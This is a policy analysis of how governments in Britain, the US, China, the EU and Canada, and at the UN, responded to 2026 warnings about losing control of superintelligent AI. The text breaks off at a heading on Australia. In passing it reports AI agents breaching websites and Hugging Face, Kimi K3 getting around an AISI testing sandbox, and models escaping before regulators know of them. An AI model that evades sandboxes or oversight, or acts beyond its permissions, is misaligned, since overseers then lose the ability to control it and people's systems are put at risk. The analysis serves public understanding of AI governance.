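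The government's funding is a firmer commitment than the compact. The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Much of that would be worth spending even if superintelligence never arrived. On 2 December, Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks.

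The G20 could adopt the compact only if the United States and China both accepted the wording, and even then, G20 declarations are political promises that no court enforces. The first guardrail, "AI does what we want", is also hard to apply because, according to AISI's directors, nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. A government that took the guardrail literally would have to forbid the most advanced models until someone found a method. If the guardrail only meant that developers should try, most could say that they already comply. The compact's strength depends on which meaning AISI adopts in its standards, and on whether it specifies what should happen when a developer fails.

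Some critics had called for a stronger policy before Burnham spoke. *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, a PoliticsHome opinion article from the early weeks of his government, argued that Britain must prepare for the possibility that even the makers of the most advanced systems cannot reliably control them. AISI's letter strengthens that premise by warning that safety methods may not be adequate. That warning is hard to reconcile with a policy of asking companies to be "transparent and responsible". If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will have grown almost sixfold by the time G20 leaders reach Manchester. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then to act, but announced no restriction that would apply sooner.

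British ministers have a reason to be cautious about regulation. Most frontier developers are American and can withhold their models from British testers, as Anthropic reportedly did. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI's position as delicate, because it keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China while calls for regulation grow. A tough British law could reduce the access that makes the institute's warnings credible. This is an argument against a ban by Britain alone, but a much weaker one against a duty to report incidents or a ban agreed by the main AI powers.

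The prime minister's wording is the easiest target for a charge of alarmism. Burnham told MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist, but "a dangerous tipping point" is a stronger claim than two directors who are "highly uncertain" can support. A sceptic could add that people still led most research at Anthropic, that AISI quickly contained its own rogue agents, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found AI-assisted attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. These points are evidence against the idea that control is already slipping away. They are weaker evidence against the directors' claim, which was about the direction of change. To dispute that claim, the sceptic would need a reason to expect the trends in AI-led research and task length to slow down.

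Burnham's measures come nowhere near stifling a useful industry, which is what critics of alarmism usually fear frightened governments will do. If the warning proves wrong, Britain will have spent a year of diplomacy on a problem that was less urgent than it seemed, but it will still have better cyber defences.

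## Why does the Trump administration reject the warnings while restricting some models?

British ministers accept the warning about loss of control but have restricted no AI company. In the United States, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax on 14 September 2026. Three months earlier, his officials had made one American developer withdraw its two best models and pressed another to limit a release. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the officials worried about who might use a powerful model, while the warnings Trump rejected are about whether anyone can control one.

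### The administration's reasoning

The administration starts from the view that the United States is in a race with China. In July 2025, Trump promised "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", as CIO Dive reported. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar" and now an adviser, spoke that day of a global competition that the United States wanted to win. Vice President JD Vance calls it an arms race. Trump stresses the danger that if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the same technology would still arrive, but a rival government would control it. In a CBS interview covered in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he objected to rules that would put America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had none.

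The administration also holds that the risks can be managed, although its members differ on who should manage them. Trump presented himself as the safeguard in posts reproduced in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that he had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. In November he claimed that his team had been ready to arrest the head of a top AI lab, but *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head* (Wilkins, 2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed. Sacks leaves safety to the developers, and said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

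The last argument is that the warnings serve the people who make them. Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and the threat from open-source AI, which competes with the big companies' paid products. Vance, more mildly, told reporters that he found it "a little bit weird" for so many AI companies to beg for regulation, and that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). He added that the administration had concerns about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly.

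Trump and Vance contradict each other about what the companies stand to gain. Vance's Trojan horse comparison implies that regulation would help the companies that ask for it, while Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right about the cost, the company heads are speaking against their own interests, which usually makes people more believable. The other side has financial interests too. Jensen Huang was running Nvidia, which sells the chips, when he took a call from Trump on stage in September and agreed that the alarm was excessive. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that ten administration officials may hold up to $43.8 million of stock in SpaceX or xAI. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they can't settle whether a superintelligence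 would obey anyone.

The China argument is stronger, since no American law can make Chinese developers wait. How much it justifies depends on the odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that slowing down would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point and raise the chance of China taking the lead by 20 points. Slowing down would be worth it only if the catastrophe were more than 20 times as bad as a Chinese lead, and many people would put human extinction well above that. If the danger is a hoax, slowing down prevents no catastrophe and only raises the chance of a Chinese lead. Calling the danger a hoax and calling it manageable can therefore lead to different policies, even though Trump has used both claims to argue for the same one.

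Winning also helps only if the winner can control what it has built. An American superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would be no safer for Americans than a Chinese one. The administration's case therefore depends on the claim that the risks can be managed, for which it has offered the least evidence. Trusting a president or developers doesn't provide a way to control a model, and AISI's directors say nobody has a reliable one yet. The administration could fairly reply that nobody has shown catastrophe to be likely either.

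### Did the view change, or only the tone?

Trump's public statements on AI rules swung back and forth during the autumn:

- On 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, he acknowledged the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and blamed unidentified "negative forces" for the warnings, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).
- On 14 September he posted that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI was pleasing only China.
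- On 19 September he announced an AI Force.
- By 25 September he wanted AI left "exactly where it is", a position that Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.
- On 29 September he had technology executives to lunch and preferred self-regulation to government rules, in the account of The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026).
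- On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force.
- On 8 November CBS broadcast the interview in which he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats.
- On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He went on, in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

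Trump's tone changed much more than his view. The November interview looks like a reversal only when compared with the hoax posts. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported the day before those posts that he was not against some guardrails. Eight weeks later he used nearly the same words, and Reuters still found it unclear how much he would accept. Throughout, he insisted on keeping ahead of China and opposed rules strong enough to slow American companies.

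By November he had conceded that the technology has "bad elements", but he may have meant fraud or hacking. Someone can worry about hackers and still think a robot takeover is absurd, so the concession doesn't show that he now takes loss of control seriously.

Politics explains the softer language at least as well as new evidence does. Before the midterm elections, voters were angry about data centres and worried about jobs. Republicans lost the House and the Senate, which CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) calls "an extraordinary midterm repudiation". Trump made his offer to the Democrats that same week.

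Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a new name for AI in general, so the Super Intelligence Force is not specifically a response to superintelligence. He told reporters at the September lunch that he would put the term into government documents "because it's not artificial". The force's purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

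Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Trump said the force would protect American lives, but he had set out no powers, specific actions or oversight for it, according to The News International (2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*), so there is little to judge it by.

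### What the government restricted

Trump's officials had already gone further than his speeches suggest, though in a different direction from the Biden administration. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. Its definition of such models listed three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. Officials never used the order to take a model off the market. Trump revoked it in January 2025, which Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* interprets as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation.

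Trump took more than 16 months to produce a fuller order of his own. He called off one signing on 21 May 2026, saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed a revised version on 2 June.

In that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told agencies to develop a secret test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government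 choose together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have similar tools. Under one clause, none of this can be read as authorizing a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. To obey such a ban, a company that cannot check every user's nationality probably has to withdraw the model from everyone.

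On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as the best route to a wider release but did not want it to become "the long-term default".

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, had expected this. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order made approval compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and notes that officials reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it.

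Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without a statute. But the Commerce Department already has statutory power over exports, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to challenge its use of that power in court. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the outcome as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Developers can't plan around such decisions, and the public can't tell what standard a withdrawn model failed to meet.

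Critics also doubt the administration's motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the model did not seriously frighten officials, and that they were punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its systems. The administration was feuding with Anthropic, and Trump later boasted of restraining the company, but the feud does not explain why officials put similar pressure on OpenAI two weeks later. The NSA was also reportedly using Mythos for its own offensive cyber operations, which suggests that the government found the model useful and wanted to decide who else had it. A rule issued in November fits the same pattern by requiring data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get an American licence before they pass on advanced chips.

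These restrictions fit poorly with the administration's argument about the race with China. RANE warns that limiting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win customers, and Trump says the same about regulation. His officials accepted that risk when they saw a specific danger to security. They accept some restrictions that slow companies down in order to guard against cyberattacks, but have so far accepted none to guard against loss of control.

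The June order does not mention loss of control. The test of cyber skills might still catch part of the problem, because a model would need hacking skills to escape onto outside computers. But it covers only some of the relevant abilities, and does not measure whether a model tends to use them against its operators. Whatever its score, a model could deceive its operators or do only what it was asked to do.

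Government access also comes too late to address this risk. The government gets access to a model before the company's partners do, but the company may already have been running it internally for weeks. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer, points out that Anthropic staff were using Mythos about a month before the government knew it existed. A model capable of escaping could do so in that time, before a president serving as the guardrail knew there was anything to stop.

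Self-regulation had a mixed record by the time of Trump's September lunch. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had got into the websites of three federal agencies, following their July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The day before the lunch, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model. This shows that a company can hold a product back without a law requiring it, though the breaches suggest that it may recognize the need late.

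### The split inside the White House

The administration argued about the June order for months. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes reported tension between fear of AI-accelerated cyberattacks and reluctance to burden the industry. According to Transformer, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent, and national cyber director Sean Cairncross revived the order after Trump pulled it in May. Sacks, who had led the attempts to kill it, presented the final version as a success. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposed the order, called it "a significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing".

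Such accounts rely partly on insiders who have a stake in which side seems to be winning, but the sequence of events supports this one. Trump abandoned the order for the reason Sacks's side gave, then signed it within two weeks. By mid-September he was repeating Sacks's claim that the panic was manufactured. The security officials seem to have had more influence over what the government did, and Sacks more over what Trump said about it.

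Commentators call the officials who wanted the order the "safety" wing. The label can mislead because these officials reportedly argued for the order on the basis of cyberattacks, so a victory for them doesn't advance the cause of people who fear extinction.

### Where Congress stands

Members of both parties have raised the control problem for years. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley questioned Sam Altman, who proposed that the government license the most powerful models. In June 2025, at a hearing of the House select committee on China, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, argued that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released before people knew it was safe. He thus rejected the idea that the United States must choose between safety and the AI race, although his approach depends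 on China agreeing.

The most serious attempt at a federal law in 2026 was a 269-page draft published in early June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covered catastrophic risks. The publication Transformer considered it the best AI safety bill so far but doubted it would advance. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. The draft would also have blocked some state laws for three years. Some senior Republicans wanted to block more of them, while Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida, disagreed with Trump that the federal government should override the states at all.

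Most other proposals from that period were about money, jobs or weapons. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wanted to take half of the major AI companies' stock for a public fund. Among Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren favoured a tax on data centres, Ron Wyden favoured a levy to help displaced workers, and Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to stop the Defense Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The Republican-led House Energy and Commerce Committee suspected China of stirring up opposition to data centres. Members of Congress can strongly oppose or support AI companies without having any view on superintelligence.

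The September warnings from company heads did not immediately change this. They met "political intransigence" in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), although calls in Congress for stronger oversight had grown by the end of the month. The midterms then removed one obstacle, because Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and no longer need to worry about giving Republicans a success before an election. A bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

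## What do China's leaders say about losing control of AI?

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI more readily than President Trump does, although Americans who argue for racing China assume that Beijing would not slow down for safety. Xi Jinping has called for measures to prevent a loss of control, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. China still has no law requiring developers to test for the danger.

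### Whose words carry weight

Chinese sources on AI differ enormously in authority. From most to least authoritative, they are:

1. Xi's own words, which ministries and party bodies treat as the line to follow.
2. Documents of the state and party. Laws come first among these, because they establish who must act and what happens to those who don't. Frameworks and guidelines are weaker.
3. Party journals, which officials read to learn what the party considers acceptable.
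4. State-backed scientists, who advise the government but speak for themselves.
5. Outside analysts, who interpret all of the above.

The journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") belongs to the party's Central Committee, and its editors are supposed to keep it consistent with the party's position. A statement in *Qiushi* is therefore better evidence of what the party accepts than a scientist's warning, which may not reflect the view of anyone in government. But an essay, unlike a law, can't give regulators new powers or expose companies to fines.

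The language mostly gets milder as the authority of the speaker rises. Scientists talk about extinction, while Xi talks about human control.

Xi made one of his clearest statements on the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control", including laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems. The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence and so had a reason to pick encouraging passages. "Human control" can also refer to more than control of superintelligence. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That promise concerns what people delegate to machines, and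 it would make sense even if superintelligence were impossible.

### The framework and the promised law

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has been more specific in an AI safety governance framework whose drafting it guided. The Straits Times (2026) traces the framework's development in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The first version, from September 2024, left open the possibility that a future AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The revision a year later added that such a system might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that this principle was about risks to human survival and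 development.

That is close to the Western argument for existential risk. The odd addition is self-awareness, which the argument doesn't need.

The framework is guidance. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued more detailed guidelines for AI agents that require developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, so the term probably refers to agents that go wrong in ordinary use, like those that troubled Britain and America that summer. Developers may commission outside safety assessments but don't have to. Anthropic has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not.

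Stronger rules may follow. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If "whole life cycle" includes training, the standards could apply to a model while it is still inside the company, a stage that American pre-release access largely misses. So far the agency has only promised rules, and nobody outside the government knows whether they will cover loss of control.

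### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, Qing wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even endanger human survival.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers interpret the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The stronger meaning is plausible, because Qing says elsewhere that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution.

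All this takes up one sentence of a long essay, at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing does not ask anyone to slow down, and wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment within red lines that nobody may cross. Qing proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, so research on controlling AI would have to wait. The guiding principles come from Xi's July speech, which put open, innovation-driven development first among its four points and safety second.

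On 27 November the journal's website published a shorter piece, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which repeated the warning word for word. The editors could have left the sentence out if they regretted it, so it was probably not a slip.

State-backed scientists had been saying such things for years. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who helps lead China's counterpart to AISI, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". His colleague Zeng Yi signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023, and said in April 2026 that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. In January 2026 the party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, printed a conversation between Zeng and one of its commentators about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng, 2026,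 *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). This suggests that the party was comfortable discussing the subject, but not that it shared Zeng's fears.

### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Before the main talks on the 24th, Trump said that superintelligence, his name for AI in general, would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also", in remarks carried by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He spoke before the meeting, so he can't have been reporting what Xi said in it.

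The Chinese record of the talks contains nothing like it. Each side presented the other's leader as agreeing with its own position. In *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, an account for the state news agency Xinhua, Li and Yan (2026) report that Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He wanted to continue their dialogue on AI, prevent misuse together, and keep the technology under human control. Li and Yan also report that Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Two days later, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

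The two governments' lists of results match more closely. The seventh of eight agreed points in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) found the same two items in the White House fact sheet, but no definition of an incident.

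The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua kept the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence. When journalists asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice (Xinhua, 2026, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*). The name is therefore not evidence that Beijing agreed to talks about machines far beyond human ability.

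Trump was right in the narrow sense that the summit left AI development where it was, because neither government agreed to limit what its companies could build. But the two sides held nearly opposite positions on global governance. Xi had asked in July for a "consensus-based global governance framework", while Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

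The two leaders met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's summary includes no reply from Trump about this. The next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Within the previous two months, Trump had described China as wanting no change. Xi's statements had stayed much the same over that period.

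### Applying AI widely, or building superintelligence?

Most of China's published AI policy is about using the technology. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese companies help by publishing their models' weights, which lets others run the models on their own computers. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), an essay on AI development and governance, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 among these open-weight models. They can cost less than a tenth as much to use as comparable closed American models.

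No published national plan appears to make superintelligence a target. Companies show more of that ambition. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence.

Investment in computing serves both aims. China's "East Data, West Computing" programme places data centres in regions with plentiful energy. They could run hospital software or train a model that helps design its successor, so an outsider can't tell from the programme which aim matters more to Beijing.

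### Is the concern sincere?

Chinese warnings about AI are partly self-interested, but they don't seem intended to slow American companies. Qing condemns export controls in the same essay that warns about human survival, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips was still unresolved when Xi appealed for cooperation there. But a campaign to slow American companies would presumably ask them to slow down, which Qing never does. When Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. A government trying to hold back American laboratories would seem to have little reason to reject such an offer, unless it expected the slowdown to bind China too.

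A more plausible diplomatic motive is to win over developing countries. In 2026 China founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Qing presents as a response to the wishes of the Global South. Talking about human control makes China look like the responsible power, but its leaders could still believe their own warnings.

The main evidence that China's concern is real is that its officials have raised the issue consistently. A Chinese ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The regulator added loss of control to its guidance for Chinese developers in 2024 and strengthened the passage a year later, well before the American alarm of September 2026.

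China has given up very little because of this concern. In August, Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AISI. According to Zhou, the model ranked fourth of 189 in one independent comparison, and its weights are public, so nobody can recall the copies. A government that thought loss of control was close would find that release hard to justify. China's security officials also seem more worried about American models than Chinese ones. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned of hacking rather than loss of control, saying that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

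The evidence so far best fits the view that China's leaders are sincerely concerned about losing control of AI but put economic growth first. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. The assessment deals largely with content, but officials could add tests of whether a model copies itself or evades shutdown. Their failure to do so suggests that they consider the danger either a low priority or distant, and it is difficult to tell which from outside. Britain's government has not imposed binding safety requirements on AI developers either, yet few people conclude that its warnings are insincere.

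Future decisions would separate the three readings better than more speeches:

| Decision to watch | If the concern is real | If it is diplomacy | If growth comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for loss of control before release | Binding on Chinese developers | Proposed mainly for other countries | Voluntary, or full of exemptions |
| Limits on automated AI research | Accepted at home, with checks | Demanded of American companies | Postponed until Chinese companies catch up |
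| Public release of model weights | Restricted above a set level of capability | Restricted only if rivals benefit | Encouraged at every level |
| Use of the incident channel | Prompt reports about Chinese models | Complaints about American models | Little use |

Limits on automated research would be the most convincing evidence that China's leaders take losing control of AI seriously, because they would slow the work most likely to close the gap with the United States. The lack of such limits is weaker evidence that they don't, since the United States has set none either and a country that acted alone could not be sure its rival would follow. It is fairer to expect binding tests soon, because China could introduce them without American consent and the promised AI law is an obvious place for them.

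## Where do other governments and the United Nations stand?

If anyone builds superintelligence, most governments will have little say in it but will have to live with the result. The leading developers are American and Chinese, so an Australian or Canadian law can restrict what they sell in those countries but can't stop them from training a model at home. This gives other governments a reason to act together, and some of them tried to do so in September 2026.

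President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement at the UN General Assembly on 21 September. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries the names of leaders from 20 countries and of the European Commission's president. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They made three requests:

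1. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models cross a capability threshold.

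The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes this as a demand for binding measures. That reading is generous, because the leaders addressed the first request to companies and did not say who would make the testing mandatory. They also did not mention extinction or superintelligence, but planning for an emergency meeting of states suggests they think some future models might be too dangerous to leave to their developers.

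Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were on the first list of signatories. The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier models, were not, and neither were Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea.

### The European Union's forecast for 2026

Governments almost never put an early date on a major advance in AI. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, the EU's executive, did so at a budget conference on 20 May 2025, while arguing for flexible spending rather than safety rules. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* reproduces the passage, in which she concluded that the next budget would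 have to "respond fast".

Von der Leyen had been much less sure in 2023. That September she quoted the extinction warning in her annual address and proposed a global panel on AI like the UN's climate panel, the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported. Two months later, at Bletchley, she said "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason" (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). At the Paris summit in February 2025, she said that "some expect" models close to human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*), and three months later she changed "some expect" to "we expect".

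On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America asked her to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their letter, which peberanek (2025) reproduces in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, explains that after a lengthy process the Commission disclosed it had based the forecast on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. The scientists called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

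They also wanted the Commission to examine the companies' claims properly and seek impartial evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). According to The National (2025), they worried that baseless hype was feeding a speculative bubble and that depending on technology executives could weaken the Commission's ability to regulate them. Within a week the letter had more than 200 signatures. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the AI Continent plan, the Commission's programme for expanding European AI, contained the same speculation.

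The scientists had good reason to object to the Commission's evidence. All three executives sell AI models or the chips that run them. An obvious alternative was the international scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, which had published its first full edition four months before the speech. But the scientists went too far in complaining that the executives' statements lacked "formal proof", since nobody can prove a forecast.

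The forecast has held up better than its weak sources gave reason to expect, given how fast models improved on METR's long tasks. Those are largely software tasks, and "approach human reasoning" is so vague that much weaker results might have met it. Even so, an official who kept planning for 2050 would have made a bigger mistake than one who relied on the forecast. The scientists' objection to the Commission's method would stand whether or not the forecast came true, because a forecast made for poor reasons can still be right.

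Von der Leyen's forecast was also not about superintelligence, and EU policy on dangerous models does not depend on that forecast. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists loss of control as a risk that developers should assess. When von der Leyen signed the September 2026 call, she endorsed human control of AI without giving any dates.

### Canada's answer to the September warnings

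On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded the next day. In CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026), he acknowledged "real concerns" but said that such warnings were not new and that both regulation and technology offered solutions. A week later, at a conference in Montreal, someone asked him whether AI poses an existential risk. BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI* (2026) reports that he did not answer directly. He said "We take all the risks seriously" and called the growing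 appetite for regulation a "good thing".

His regulatory proposal on 9 September was privacy legislation, with a new regulator to hold big companies to account. That might help people whose data a company misuses, but it is hard to see what a privacy regulator would do about a model that resists shutdown.

Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI developed by Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero. That is up to six times the $50 million that Canada's recent AI strategy gave the country's own AI Safety Institute. LawZero wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals in the world. If it worked, it would undercut one assumption in the argument for existential risk, that highly capable systems will have goals. But companies build agents because customers want AI that acts, and a safer system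 does not protect anyone from a competitor's dangerous one. Bengio has suggested that Scientist AI could also monitor such agents, but this would help only if their developers agreed to use it.

Solomon's refusal to answer yes or no is defensible, because experts disagree and a minister has no special knowledge. It also let him avoid explaining how much danger would justify more than research funding. His prime minister, Mark Carney, went further by signing the September call, though the call does not bind companies in Canada.

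### Australia and the Medicare breach

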